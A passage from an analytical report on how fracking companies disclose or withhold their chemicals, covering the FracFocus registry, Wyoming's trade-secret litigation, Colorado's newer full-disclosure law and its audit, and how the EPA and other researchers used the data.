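| October to December 2018 | 88% | 85% |

The advantage had disappeared by the end of 2018. The average for all version 3.0 forms still looks better, at 82% against 89%, but only because it includes the early months. Trickey and colleagues concluded that the format had not reduced withholding.

They also followed individual operators through the change, leaving out any that had used the systems approach before. Among the 33 operators that switched completely, the share of forms with something withheld fell from 92% to 78%. Among the 50 that never switched, it fell from 98% to 95%. The first group's fall was about 11 percentage points larger. The format may have caused some of that difference, but the operators chose whether to switch, so other differences between the groups could explain it too. These figures also combine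 all of 2016 to 2018, which hides the later rise.

Part of the general decline may have come from fewer typing mistakes rather than greater openness. The study counted invalid CAS numbers as withheld, and version 3.0 warned companies when they entered one.

Virginia and California were the only states where companies used the systems approach on every version 3.0 form. Companies withheld something on 49% of forms in Virginia and on none in California, where the law required them to name every ingredient. Virginia's rate was well below the national 85%, but the format didn't produce full disclosure there without a legal requirement. Across the ten states with the most forms, the correlation between using the systems approach and withholding was only −0.12.

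The study's main weakness is that it measured only the share of forms with at least one withheld ingredient. If a company went from withholding six ingredients on every form to withholding one, the study would have recorded no improvement. Trickey and colleagues acknowledged this and said they couldn't do better without knowing how many chemicals each withheld entry covered.

Some evidence suggests that an improvement of this kind took place. Underhill and colleagues counted 149,141 withheld records other than proppants in 2014 and 43,595 in 2022. Dividing by the number of jobs gives about 5.4 per job in 2014 and 3.4 in 2022. The systems approach may have contributed to that fall, although companies may also have combined several secret chemicals into one entry. The format still failed to produce complete forms, which matter most to someone who needs to know everything that went into a particular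 well.

The new format's failure to reduce trade-secret claims isn't very surprising. The layout weakened one reason for secrecy, the fear that a rival would reconstruct a product. But operators could write "proprietary" on the new form as easily as on the old one, and suppliers that wanted secrecy lost nothing by still insisting on it.

### The case for secrecy

Underhill and colleagues define a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A supplier that spends years finding a better friction reducer can recover the cost only if competitors can't immediately sell the same thing. The Washington Legal Foundation (2014) warned that narrowing the exemption, as the task force proposed, could hamper innovation in fracking. There is some evidence that rivals copy disclosed formulas, so the industry has reason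 to worry.

Halliburton applied in Wyoming for trade-secret protection for one chemical in AQF-2, a foaming agent, and said that disclosing the chemical would cost it about $375 million (Associated Press, 2015). The company also said that it had spent $1.4 billion over five years on technology to boost well production, and that products like AQF-2 raised production by roughly 25% compared with competitors' treatments. These are an applicant's own estimates, and the $1.4 billion seems to cover much more than one chemical. But even a small fraction of $375 million would be a serious commercial interest.

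Secrecy may also protect some safer products. Mark Watson, Wyoming's oil and gas supervisor, said many of the companies then applying for trade-secret protection wanted it for chemicals that reduced environmental damage. If disclosure made such chemicals less profitable to invent, residents could know more about the fluids being used, but those fluids could be more harmful to the environment.

Halliburton also argued that the task force had exaggerated the problem. According to Trellis, the company said that many of the chemicals in the 16% of entries that companies had withheld were not hazardous under workplace rules, or were present only in very small quantities. The first point is weak, because workplace rules cover exposure on the job and not what might reach a drinking-water well over several years. The second is stronger, but the public can't assess the danger of a small amount of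 an unknown chemical.

The case for secrecy also varies in strength by ingredient, and an ingredient can stop being secret. Watson said some companies hadn't applied to renew their protection because once-secret chemicals were now widely used in the industry. On most FracFocus forms, nothing prompts a company to reconsider its claim, so an old claim can remain long after competitors know the ingredient.

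Secrecy can do the most harm in an emergency. *An Environmental FOIA* describes a fire at a Halliburton-run well site in Ohio. A few days later, firefighters received a list of chemicals that left out those the company considered proprietary. The task force pointed out that federal law and several states' laws give officials access to trade secrets in a crisis. But the federal right formally covers only chemicals on safety data sheets, and Ohio law allowed the company to withhold the rest.

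### Who checks a claim

In most states that relied on FracFocus, a company made a secrecy claim by typing a word such as "proprietary" where the CAS number should go. The task force noted that fracking had no accepted standard for claiming the exemption and no standard procedure for verifying a claim. It recommended that states adopt strict criteria, require companies to certify that they met them, and let the public challenge the result.

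It named Wyoming as one of two models for documented claims. Since 2010, Wyoming had required companies to give the state regulator the name, CAS number and concentration of every chemical. To keep ingredients secret, a company wrote to the supervisor, attaching a justification and a separate list of the ingredients. If the supervisor agreed, the state published the justification and kept the list confidential. The regulator therefore had a record of the withheld ingredients, which FracFocus lacked.

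It is unclear how carefully the regulator reviewed the claims. Earthjustice's *Disclosing Fracking Chemicals In Wyoming* counts about 50 approved requests covering more than 190 chemicals. Earthjustice was not neutral, since it represented the landowner and environmental groups that sued over the approvals, but the court record contained even more approved requests, 65. The groups asked the state for the withheld names and CAS numbers in November 2011. The supervisor refused three times, arguing that disclosure would let competitors reverse engineer the products.

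The groups lost at first. Garrett's *Wyoming Court Finds Individual Ingredients of Hydraulic Fracturing Formulas Constitute Trade Secrets* reports that in March 2013 a district court upheld the supervisor's decision. The court asked only whether the supervisor had acted reasonably and did not examine each secret itself.

A year later the Wyoming Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil and Gas Conservation Commission* (2014). It held that courts must decide independently whether a record requested by the public is a trade secret. The supervisor and any company that joins the case bear the burden of proof. The judge can examine the disputed lists in private, so that a company can defend its claim without making the secret public.

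The court also defined "trade secret" narrowly for public records, as a secret, commercially valuable "plan, formula, process, or device" used in making goods. It must also result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to the production process. The supervisor had used a broader definition from the law that lets companies sue each other over stolen secrets. The court rejected that definition partly because Wyoming's public-records law has a separate exemption for confidential commercial information, which would be redundant if "trade secret" covered all valuable business information.

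The ruling did not decide, however, whether the names of the ingredients alone could be a trade secret. A formula clearly can be, but the groups wanted only the names. Halliburton and the state argued that competitors who also knew the wells and the local geology could work out the formula from the names, even without exact quantities. The groups' experts disagreed. The justices said a trial court had to settle this question of fact on the evidence, perhaps record by record.

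No court did so, because the parties settled in January 2015. Orrick's *Pyrrhic Victory For Parties Seeking Fracking Fluid Disclosures* had pointed out that companies could still use the exemption for confidential commercial information after the ruling. The settlement addressed part of this problem by requiring the state to demand much more factual support for claims under either exemption, according to Earthjustice's *Wyoming to Strengthen Fracking Chemical Disclosure in Response to Citizen Pressure*. Associated Press' *Deal Requires Firms to Justify Fracking Trade-Secret Claim* describes a new form with questions such as whether a trade publication had already named the ingredient. The state also had to reprocess the claims for the 128 products whose secrecy the lawsuit had challenged.

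By May 2015 the supervisor had approved six applications and rejected three or four for lack of information. Watson said of some applicants, "you could tell they didn't take it seriously". The rejected companies could try again with more detail, so a rejection didn't necessarily lead to disclosure. There were too few applications to give a reliable rejection rate, but the rejections and some companies' decisions not to reapply suggest that some earlier claims had survived only because nobody asked for much of a reason.

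FracFocus forms give a rough idea of the longer-term effect. In the second half of 2013, companies withheld information on 92% of the forms they filed for Wyoming wells. For 2014 to 2022, Underhill and colleagues put the figure at 78%. The rate also fell in neighbouring Utah and Colorado, but only by about 5 and 8 percentage points. The comparison is weak because the two sources may count claims differently, and because Wyoming reviews what companies give the state, not what they enter in FracFocus.

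Enforcement had a clearer effect on filing deadlines. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reports that in 2012, companies in Colorado filed more than a third of their forms late. In mid-2013 the regulator announced that it would start enforcing the deadline, and the share of late forms soon fell to 5%. Konschnik cautioned that this was a correlation, but she thought the response was strong. A regulator can spot a late form by comparing two dates, but judging a secrecy claim requires the ingredient list, some knowledge of the market and time to read the application.

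Even a careful review would leave gaps in the public list, because some claims meet the legal definition and the chemicals they cover stay secret. A state that wants complete lists has to stop companies from withholding any ingredients, as California and later Colorado decided to do.

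## California and Colorado: rules that require every ingredient to be named

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 4 (SB 4) in 2013, and permanent regulations followed in 2015. The law put the state in charge of collecting and publishing reports on fracking fluid. Companies had to use the systems approach, which lists ingredients separately from products.

A supplier can claim a trade secret in California, but the claim protects much less than in other states. The supplier must still give the regulator the full information and justify the claim. If the claim succeeds, the public gets a substitute list of the additive's ingredients and their CAS numbers, in any order. The supplier can therefore keep the recipe secret, including how much of each ingredient the additive contains, but not the identity of any ingredient.

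Trickey and colleagues found no withheld ingredients on any of California's 370 forms. At the national rate for version 3.0 forms, about 300 of the 370 would have had at least one withheld ingredient.

Suppliers may have kept their most closely guarded products out of California, though, so the forms there could be complete without revealing any secrets. Colorado is a better test of this kind of rule because companies frack many more wells there and outside researchers compared its new disclosures with the old ones.

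### How Colorado joins two sets of filings

Colorado has required operators to file with FracFocus since 2012, but it let them withhold trade secrets. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 22-1348* (2022) created a second system alongside the registry. Its findings complain that operators and suppliers often didn't know the chemical information they had to report. The bill therefore divides the work between the companies that know what is in a product and the companies that know where it went. The state's oil and gas regulator, the Energy and Carbon Management Commission (ECMC), puts the two together:

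1. The supplier registers each product at least 30 days before selling it or using it in Colorado. It gives the trade name and the name and CAS number of every ingredient, including any that it considers a trade secret. It also declares that the product contains no intentionally added PFAS, a large class of long-lasting and often toxic chemicals.
2. If a manufacturer won't tell the supplier what is in the product, the manufacturer has to give ECMC the names and CAS numbers itself. The supplier reports what it does know, such as the manufacturer's name and the amount of the product, and ECMC must obtain the rest.
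3. The operator reports the trade names and quantities of the products it used at each well, within 120 days of starting work.
4. ECMC looks up the ingredients of those products and combines them into one alphabetical list for the site, which shows each chemical only once even if several products contain it. It has 30 days to publish the list, without trade names or the amount of any ingredient.
5. The operator then has 30 days to send the list to residents, landowners and schools within about half a mile. The list also goes to emergency services, local governments and some public water systems, including those that draw river water up to 15 miles downstream.

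The second step covers chemicals unknown to the operator, which Colorado's earlier rule left out. Under the new law, a manufacturer must disclose its ingredients to the state, though it may still keep its recipe from its customers.

*Chemical Disclosure*, ECMC's guidance for companies, explains that suppliers register products on Form 46. Operators report their use of these products on Form 46A by selecting from the registered list, so they never type in an ingredient. One registration can cover every well that uses the product, which should prevent inconsistencies like those in the FracFocus ingredient lists for Plexsurf 240e. A mistake in the registration will also appear in the report for every well that uses the product, though it should be easier to correct.

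The arrangement makes operators newly dependent on their suppliers, because an operator can't select a product that nobody has registered. Under the guidance, operators should contact the supplier if a product is unregistered, and should preferably check before using it. A supplier new to the system must first send in a paper registration with an ink signature, which can take several weeks to process.

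Colorado's public list also gives no quantities, so readers can't distinguish a trace chemical from one that a company used by the tonne. FracFocus gives a maximum concentration for each ingredient. ECMC's public search page, *Operator Chemical Disclosures*, also covers each location as a whole, and one location often contains many wells. Readers need FracFocus for the amounts and the state's site for the identities. They may sometimes be able to match a secret entry in FracFocus to a name on the state's list.

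The timing doesn't help people who want to test their water before fracking starts. If everyone uses the full time allowed, neighbours receive the list 180 days after work begins. In its guidance, ECMC promises to email the list to the operator within one business day, which would shorten the wait by about a month, but most of the wait comes from the 120 days allowed to the operator.

### Two years of missing disclosures

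The duties took effect on 31 July 2023. Suppliers of products already on the market were supposed to register them a month earlier, and the first public lists were due by 28 December. But according to ECMC's *2025 Annual Report of Chemical Disclosures* (2025), the agency and the state's technology office set up the reporting database only in 2024. Companies were therefore legally required to report before the state had finished the database.

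The legislature had appropriated $61,500 for information technology in the first year, far less than FracFocus costs to maintain each year, though FracFocus is a national registry. The small budget may have contributed to the delay, although ECMC's director, Julie Murphy, later said only that the database was a complex project involving many people.

*Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret in Colorado* (Horwitt, 2025) reports that the first lists appeared in September 2024, nine months late, after the Colorado chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility filed a public-records request for them earlier that month. The chapter published Horwitt's audit in May 2025 with the Colorado Sierra Club and the FracTracker Alliance, a non-profit that analyses oil and gas data. All three groups wanted stronger disclosure, but their method was simple and others could repeat it.

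The audit used FracFocus to list wells where disclosure was due. Open-FF, which did the analysis, selected the 1,114 Colorado wells where fracking had taken place since 31 July 2023 and had begun at least 150 days before 1 May 2025. It then looked for each well's location on the state's website and found disclosures for 439 wells (39%) and none for the other 675. Of the 31 companies operating the wells, 20 had no disclosures on the site.

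The true number of wells with overdue disclosures may have been higher. A well that was never fracked wouldn't be in FracFocus, even if a company had used other chemicals in it. If the law covers drilling, the audit also missed wells that were fracked recently but where drilling had begun long enough ago for a disclosure to be due.

Open-FF estimates that FracFocus forms for the 675 missing wells showed more than 30 million pounds of trade-secret chemicals, whose identities the new law should have made public. FracFocus still covered Colorado's wells much better than the system meant to fill its gaps, and without FracFocus the auditors couldn't easily have shown how much was missing.

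It is harder to say who was at fault. In March 2025, ECMC told the physicians' group that some companies had not complied and that it had received filings from 23 suppliers and 21 operators. FracFocus showed at least 29 operators with wells covered by the law, so some had clearly not filed. But a week later the state's website listed only nine operators. ECMC had apparently received some filings that did not lead to a public list, and Horwitt acknowledged that the agency might share the blame.

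The missing disclosures were also concentrated in a few companies. Chevron and two of its subsidiaries, PDC Energy and Noble Energy, operated 377 of the 675 wells without lists. Lists for those wells alone would have raised coverage from 39% to 73%. A few companies could therefore raise the figure quickly, and its low level doesn't mean that most of the industry was equally resistant.

ECMC acknowledges in its guidance that House Bill 22-1348 sets deadlines but doesn't specify penalties. Horwitt argued that the general oil and gas rules applied, with fines from $200 to $15,000 a day for each violation. At the lowest rate, counting only from the fracking dates, operators would have owed about $37 million if they were responsible for all the missing disclosures. Because it's uncertain who was at fault, the figure is a better indication of how much power the regulator had than of what companies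 owed.

### What the 97% measures

Reporting improved soon after the audit came out. Capital & Main's October 2025 investigation, *Oil and Gas Companies Used Banned Toxic Chemicals Near the Rocky Mountains*, reports that Murphy announced about 97% compliance at a public meeting on 3 September. ECMC repeated the figure in its annual report to the legislature but did not say what it was 97% of.

Citizen Portal's *ECMC issues warning letters, NOAVs as chemical-disclosure compliance rises after report* (2025), an AI-written summary of the commission's 9 July meeting, is the best clue to what the 97% measures. It says ECMC's staff explained the audit's 39% as the share of wells on FracFocus that had a Form 46A, then gave their own, more recent rates. If they used the same measure, the 97% is the share of wells on FracFocus for which the operator has told the state which products it used.

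| Date in 2025 | Share of wells reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 39% | Horwitt |
| Mid-May | 55–56% | Citizen Portal |
| 7 June | 89% | Citizen Portal |
| Early September | about 97% | ECMC |

The first two figures may not be fully comparable. The audit counted wells with a list on the public website, while ECMC could also count forms it had received but not yet published. Still, most of the increase came in a few weeks around the audit's release on 20 May, and ECMC's staff attributed the increase to the meetings and other outreach that followed the release.

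According to Citizen Portal, ECMC followed up on 8 July with nine formal warning letters, giving operators ten days to file. Capital & Main reports more than a dozen letters and says that ECMC closed most of the cases once the companies had filed. The letters probably helped get the last few companies to report, but reporting had already reached 89% a month before 8 July. The companies had apparently been able to report for some time and did so once somebody published a list of what was missing.

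A rate of 97% is a large improvement, but if it measures what it seems to, it is a poor guide to the quality of the filings. A form would count even if it arrived a year late or a supplier left out half of a product's ingredients. A well missing from both FracFocus and the state system would be left out of the calculation. ECMC's own records of drilled wells could help it find such cases.

The audit also checked the contents of the lists, with less encouraging results. The 439 wells with disclosures were on 44 well pads, the cleared sites from which companies drill groups of wells. For every pad, the state's list was missing at least one chemical that the operator had openly named on FracFocus. Some of these chemicals may have been entered on FracFocus by mistake, but a gap at every pad suggests a more general problem.

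Horwitt's other example is less convincing. Verdad Resources had fracked 15 wells at the Arnold pad in Weld County, and its FracFocus forms listed 12 distinct trade-secret ingredients totaling about 2 million pounds. Horwitt reasoned that the state's list should therefore contain at least 12 chemicals that weren't named on FracFocus, but it contained only two.

That reasoning assumes no company had named any of the 12 elsewhere on the same forms. But a supplier can withhold a common chemical in one product while another supplier names it. The state's combined list would then show the chemical only once, so it wouldn't look new. Two of the withheld entries, "acrylamide copolymer" and "hydrotreated distillate", made up about 93% of the secret mass, and both descriptions fit chemicals that companies often name. Some of the 12 may have been missing, but the comparison can't show that ten were.

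The two new names are both for formaldehyde polymers, one of them made with nonylphenol. That one is probably the "oxyalkylated nonyl phenolic resin" listed on the FracFocus forms at about 4,400 pounds. If so, readers can get the chemical's identity from the state registry and its weight from FracFocus.

ECMC's annual report is an unreliable guide to how widely companies use each chemical. Its tables are supposed to give the number of wells where companies used each one, and the 2024 figure for water is 4,429 wells. The audit found only 1,114 fracked wells in the 16 months from the end of July 2023. Water is an ingredient of many products, so the table probably counts it several times for the same well. It may also overcount other common ingredients in this way.

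### What companies can still leave out

Colorado's law bars ECMC from protecting any chemical's name or CAS number as a trade secret, but it still allows that protection for formulas and processes. Under the guidance, a supplier that claims a trade secret may withhold only the exact quantities of the ingredients.

A larger dispute concerns drilling fluids, which companies use to lubricate the drill bit and do other jobs when they drill a well, before fracturing it. Horwitt found that operators had reported to ECMC only the products that also appeared on their FracFocus forms, which suggests they were leaving out drilling products.

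This matters for drinking water because the drill passes through aquifers before the company has cased the hole in steel and concrete. According to Capital & Main, Ohio and West Virginia require companies to disclose drilling chemicals, and records there show that they have used substances that Colorado bans from fracking fluid.

The disagreement is about the term "downhole operations", which the law defines as "oil and gas production operations that are conducted underground". ECMC's community relations manager, Kristin Kemp, told Capital & Main that the agency interprets the term to mean fracking. The audit's sponsors think it covers everything a company does underground, including drilling.

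The law's text gives ECMC some support. Many of its definitions, including those for additives, base fluids and proppants, concern only fracking. The word "production" might also exclude the work of making the well.

But fracking also usually takes place before a well starts producing, so a strict reading of "production" would exclude it too. The law separately defines a "hydraulic fracturing treatment", a term the legislature could have used if it meant only fracking. The law's opening findings also mention chemicals used in both "the drilling and stimulation of these wells". The broader reading therefore seems stronger. Kemp treated the question more as a policy choice than as an existing duty, saying the agency was discussing the costs and benefits of extending the requirement.

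If drilling counts, the 97% figure leaves out a stage of the work, and the deadlines fell much earlier. Horwitt found that drilling at the audited wells started a median of almost 240 days before fracking, so disclosure of the drilling chemicals would usually have been due before fracking began.

The law also relies on companies' word about PFAS. Suppliers and operators each tick a box to say that a product contains none. The Sierra Club and other groups want the state to test the fluid that comes back up after fracking and compare the results with the disclosures. Kemp said that ECMC would consider whether such tests were necessary.

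### Banned chemicals on the forms

The new lists revealed more than the old forms. Capital & Main found a well pad in Weld County where the state's database listed 30 chemicals missing from FracFocus. It also found quaternary ammonium compounds at 59 locations. Tracey Woodruff, who studies reproductive health and the environment at the University of California, San Francisco, was shocked to see the compounds on the list because they are toxic to reproduction and development.

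The lists were more immediately useful for enforcing Rule 437, which has banned certain chemicals from fracking fluid in Colorado since 15 January 2021. Previously, a company could have hidden a banned chemical from anyone reading its FracFocus form by writing "proprietary". Once suppliers had to name every ingredient, ECMC could compare the lists with its table of banned substances.

By October 2025, ECMC had issued notices of alleged violation to ten companies. Capital & Main reported that the disclosures involved dozens of wells and three substances: 1,4-dioxane, which can cause cancer; the solvent 2-butoxyethanol; and the dye FD&C Blue No. 1. Companies and regulators concluded that the dye was on the forms by mistake.

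Each company had to explain how it would keep banned chemicals out of its fluids, assess whether they had harmed public health, and audit every fluid it had used since the ban began. Seven of the ten replied to Capital & Main:

- Ausco Petroleum, Verdad Resources, Bison IV Operating and Petro Operating said that the banned chemicals were on their disclosure forms in error.
- PDC Energy said that it had not used any prohibited chemicals in its fracking fluids.
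- Kerr-McGee, a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum, said that it had discovered a banned chemical, stopped the operation and reported itself to the state.
- Laramie Energy said that nobody had added the chemical, which might be a contaminant from a chemical process, and that it was still investigating.

Kerr-McGee's reply is the clearest evidence that the notices reflected at least some actual use of a banned chemical. The claims of error are harder to judge because a company accused of breaking the rule has an obvious reason to say it made a reporting mistake. However, the regulators' conclusion about the dye shows that some entries were wrong.

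If the entries were correct, companies had used banned chemicals for months or years without anyone noticing. If they were wrong, companies had given the state false information about what they put underground, and the mistakes came to light only because they involved banned substances. The forms alone don't show which explanation is right, but suppliers' production records or tests on stored samples might.

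ECMC's annual report, which was due in January 2026, describes "potential isolated use" of banned chemicals and says that enforcement was still under way. Its tables show 2-butoxyethanol at one well in 2025 and don't list 1,4-dioxane or the dye in any year. These entries are hard to reconcile with notices that covered dozens of wells. Companies may have corrected their entries before ECMC compiled the tables, but the report doesn't explain the difference. A legislator who relied on the report would learn little about what the disclosures had uncovered.

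ECMC's *4th Quarter 2025 HB 14-1356 Report* lists 13 penalty orders, none for breaking Rule 437. It includes a penalty of about $1.6 million against Ausco for other violations, in notices from 2022 to 2024. ECMC suspended all but $41,000 of that penalty. The orders came between about four months and more than three years after the first notice, so the lack of a penalty by the end of 2025 doesn't mean ECMC had dropped the banned-chemical cases.

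In a separate case, six operators unknowingly filed falsified data about toxic substances at 344 drill sites, the Colorado Sun (2026) reports. They included two of the ten companies, Kerr-McGee and Extraction Oil & Gas. In June 2026, ECMC approved settlements under which the operators will pay about $2 million in fines and contributions to public projects. At least one state regulator thought this was too little.

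## How regulators and researchers used the registry

In 2010, before FracFocus existed, Congress urged the EPA to study whether fracking affected drinking water. The agency needed to know what companies were pumping underground and how much water they used. The new registry soon held tens of thousands of forms with information on both, but in a format the EPA couldn't use.

### Turning PDFs back into tables

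In March 2013, GWPC gave the EPA 39,136 version 1.0 forms as PDFs, which the EPA and a contractor, the Cadmus Group, had to turn back into tables. According to the EPA's report on building the database, this was hard because a table in a PDF is only a set of lines and characters placed on a page, and text that wrapped onto a second row could shift later values into the wrong fields. The conversion program realigned the values by searching for the longitude, which is always negative in the United States.

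The program could read nothing on 606 forms and only the well details on another 1,513, often because companies had added or removed columns. Some companies had also filed corrected forms but couldn't withdraw the originals. The EPA found such duplicates for 228 wells and kept the most recently modified file for each. The public PDFs don't show when a file was modified, so an outside researcher couldn't have made the same choice.

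EPA's *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data* (2015) drew on 36,544 usable forms, containing about 1.2 million ingredient records. The agency could identify the chemical in 65% of the records. The other 430,481 had no valid CAS number, but companies had marked only 129,311 records as secret, using 239 different terms. The agency lost more than twice as many records to blank fields, typing errors and faulty data conversion as it did to secrecy. Some of these losses were harmless, since companies often listed water without a CAS number, but the totals suggest that better data entry could have helped researchers at least as much as fewer trade-secret claims.

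The EPA identified 692 different ingredients on FracFocus forms. The median form listed 14 additive ingredients, and methanol, hydrochloric acid and light petroleum distillates each appeared on at least 65% of forms. The agency did not extend these results to all US wells, partly because 58% of the forms came from places or periods where companies were not legally required to file them.

Cleaning the data also required some guesswork. When a chemical's name and CAS number disagreed, the EPA trusted the number. In one of its examples, the name "sodium chlorite" appeared beside the CAS number for sodium chloride, or table salt, so the agency recorded the chemical as sodium chloride. That was probably right, since the names differ by one letter. But sodium chlorite is also used in fracking, and the EPA links it to effects on the developing nervous system. If the company had typed the right name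 and the wrong number, the EPA would have recorded a hazardous chemical as table salt.

### What the drinking-water assessment could conclude

The forms were most useful to the EPA for studying water use. The EPA's final assessment, *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), compared the water volumes that companies reported for 2011 and 2012 with total water use in 401 counties. Water used for fracking generally equaled less than 1% of a county's total, but it equaled at least 10% in 26 counties, including four where it equaled at least 50%. In 17 Texas counties, the reported volume exceeded the EPA's estimate of readily available fresh water.

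Trade-secret claims did not affect these results, because a form gives the volume of water even if the company keeps the chemicals secret. But companies had reported only about half of the wells they fractured in 2011, so the true shares were probably higher in many counties.

The chemical data were harder to use. The EPA used the forms and other sources to list 1,084 chemicals that companies had used in fracking fluid between 2005 and 2013. It found that only 98 of them had a toxicity value for long-term oral exposure that met its quality requirements. Even among the 35 chemicals that appeared on at least 10% of forms, only nine had one. With full disclosure, the EPA would have known which other chemicals to look up, but it might have found little toxicity data for many of them.

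The assessment found cases of harm to drinking water at every stage of fracking, from taking the water to disposing of the waste. Some were temporary changes in water quality, while others left private wells unusable. The EPA couldn't say how common such cases were. Its 2015 draft had said it found no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts". The EPA removed this sentence after its Science Advisory Board commented on it, and later explained that it had done so because it couldn't support the claim quantitatively.

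Gaps in FracFocus contributed to this uncertainty. According to the assessment, voluntary reporting, confidential chemicals and invalid entries had left its database incomplete. The EPA also had too few measurements of water quality before, during and after fracking, which the registry never collected. The agency had considered taking them at new wells, but said it couldn't find a site that suited both the science and the companies' business needs. Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says* blamed industry pressure and the EPA's weakness for narrowing the study, which cost $29 million. Investigators can use a list of chemicals to decide what to test for, but they can't tell from it whether those chemicals reached anyone's water.

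Some critics thought the EPA should have collected the chemical data itself. Adam Kron, a lawyer at the Environmental Integrity Project, told Inside Climate News that his group had long pressed the agency to make companies report to the Toxics Release Inventory, but that the agency had refused to act. Refineries and many factories already reported to the inventory, a federal database in which the EPA decides what can stay secret.

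### State agencies and the federal land rule

Several state agencies downloaded the forms but seem to have given many of them little attention. Colorado's ECMC apparently found the forms useful as a list of fractured wells, as they were for the 2025 audit. The registry's founders probably didn't have this use in mind. This use requires only the well and the date, which companies can't claim as trade secrets, so even a form with every ingredient withheld would work.

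The federal government also planned to rely on FracFocus. In March 2015, the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, issued a fracking rule that required companies to disclose their chemicals, normally through the registry. States and industry groups sued, and a federal judge in Wyoming blocked the rule before it took effect. The Bureau repealed it in December 2017, leaving state rules to govern disclosure on federal land.

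### How Open-FF turns a form into pounds of chemical

Open-FF prepares the registry's data for research in four main steps:

1. It collects the bulk download and fills in the early chemical records from SkyTruth's archive.
2. It works out which chemical each record describes. Like the EPA, it relies on the CAS number more than the name, as FracFocus itself recommends. It also corrects misspelled names and groups the many ways of writing "proprietary".
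3. It flags duplicate filings so that the same job doesn't count twice.
4. It calculates the mass of each ingredient from its percentage of the fluid and the mass of the base fluid, which is usually water.

A gallon of water weighs about 8.34 pounds, so the 16 million gallons in the median job of 2022 weighed about 133 million pounds. If water made up 88% of the fluid, the fluid weighed about 152 million pounds in total (133 million divided by 0.88). An ingredient that made up 0.0005% of that fluid would weigh about 760 pounds.

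Underhill and colleagues made nearly the same calculation for naphthalene, which had a median share of 0.0005% in 2022, and got 754 pounds per job. But they also reported a national total of 107,113 pounds on 666 forms, an average of 161 pounds per form. The jobs that used naphthalene may have been smaller than usual, or the larger ones may have used less of it. Multiplying one median by another can therefore mislead. Calculating the mass for each job and adding up the results is safer, and Open-FF's data allow this.

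These masses are estimates, and they are more likely to be too high than too low because companies report the maximum concentration of each ingredient. A mistake in the water volume also changes the calculated mass of every ingredient on the form. Underhill and colleagues removed one record whose mass was about a hundred times larger than any other. Its form reported ten times the typical water volume for that area and period.

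Researchers can use the same method to calculate the mass of a chemical whose identity a company keeps secret, because the form usually still gives its percentage. Underhill and colleagues calculated the total mass of withheld chemicals this way. They also found that companies most often claimed secrecy for ingredients in corrosion inhibitors, friction reducers and surfactants. They could not study how toxic the withheld chemicals were or where they might travel underground, because both depend on the chemicals' identities.

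Some companies write "proprietary" in place of the CAS number but still put "1,4-dioxane" or "ethylene glycol" in the name field. Open-FF counts these entries as withheld because the name field is unreliable. That rule is reasonable, but it means the withheld total includes some chemicals that companies seem to have named.

### Searching for chemicals that affect hormones

*WellExplorer* (Wetherbee, Meeker and colleagues, 2020) combined FracFocus data with information on what the chemicals do in the body. The researchers cleaned records for 134,900 wells and found 1,276 chemicals with CAS numbers. They used those numbers to look up each chemical in T3DB, a database of toxic substances and the proteins they act on, then checked whether those proteins belonged to biological pathways that involve hormones.

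Researchers linked 34 ingredients to estrogen pathways, eight to testosterone pathways and 51 to hormone pathways in general. Alabama had an unusually high proportion of wells with ingredients linked to estrogen, as did Illinois, Ohio and Pennsylvania for testosterone. This comparison required a registry that recorded both the chemicals and the location of each well.

WellExplorer is only a starting point for research. The team counted a chemical if it acted on any protein in a pathway that also contained a hormone-related gene, which is a loose connection. WellExplorer also left out concentrations, so a trace of a chemical counted as much as a large amount.

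Withholding also makes the comparison between states less reliable. A well whose only estrogen-related ingredient is secret looks the same as a well that has none. In the EPA's earlier data, companies withheld no ingredients on the 55 forms from Alabama, but they withheld at least one on 91% of Utah's. Alabama may have looked worse partly because its companies disclosed more. Each of those 55 forms also listed almost the same number of ingredients, which suggests that companies there kept using a similar recipe. If so, a single ingredient could have produced much of the state's result.

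### Searching for PFAS

PFAS are a harder case because companies often withhold the identities of the products most likely to contain them. Physicians for Social Responsibility published a report on PFAS in fracking in 2021, and researchers have continued to search FracFocus for them. *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances in waters associated with oil and gas development* (Varonka, Jubb and colleagues, 2026) found that companies reported fluorochemicals in 674 of 60,986 wells (about 1%) between 2019 and 2023. Many of the entries were for fluorosurfactants, which companies commonly list as proprietary, without a CAS number. Some people suspect PFAS use is more common than the forms show, but industry-backed groups dispute this.

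Varonka and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Geological Survey, tested water from three wells in Weld County, Colorado. The wells' forms named no fluorochemicals, but each listed 12 to 14 proprietary ingredients, including surfactants. The team tested samples for 40 kinds of PFAS and added up the amounts:

| Sample | Total PFAS, nanograms per litre |
|---|---|
| Fresh water in storage ponds, before fracking | about 113 |
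| Mixed fracking fluid | about 69 |
| Water that came back up during the first year | 19.9 on average |

The highest PFAS total was in the pond water, before anyone had added fracking chemicals. The ponds were filled mainly from the South Platte River, which flows through Denver and collects PFAS from cities and farms. The team concluded that this water was probably one of the main sources of the PFAS in the wells. Two compounds were at higher levels in the fracking fluid than in the ponds, but the amounts were so small that the team suspected they came from contaminated mixing equipment.

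This is limited evidence against the worst suspicions about secret ingredients. The study covered only three wells, and the samples had been stored for four to five years, so the true concentrations may have been higher. A further test suggested that the water contained PFAS beyond the 40 on the list. If the companies had named their surfactants, the team could have tested for those compounds directly. But even a complete form would have missed the PFAS in the river water, because companies report only what they add to the water.

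Legislators acted before the question was settled. According to Varonka and colleagues, concern about what companies weren't disclosing helped lead Colorado to ban the sale of oil and gas products with added PFAS. New Mexico was considering a rule requiring full disclosure of fracking chemicals.

### What a fracking registry leaves out

Researchers also used FracFocus to compare the chemicals used in fracking with those used in other oilfield work. For *Comparison of chemical-use between hydraulic fracturing, acidizing, and routine oil and gas*, Stringfellow, Camarillo and colleagues (2017) used forms that companies had voluntarily filed for 1,623 California fracking jobs. They compared these with reports to a Southern California air-quality agency, which required companies to disclose chemicals used in drilling and routine maintenance as well.

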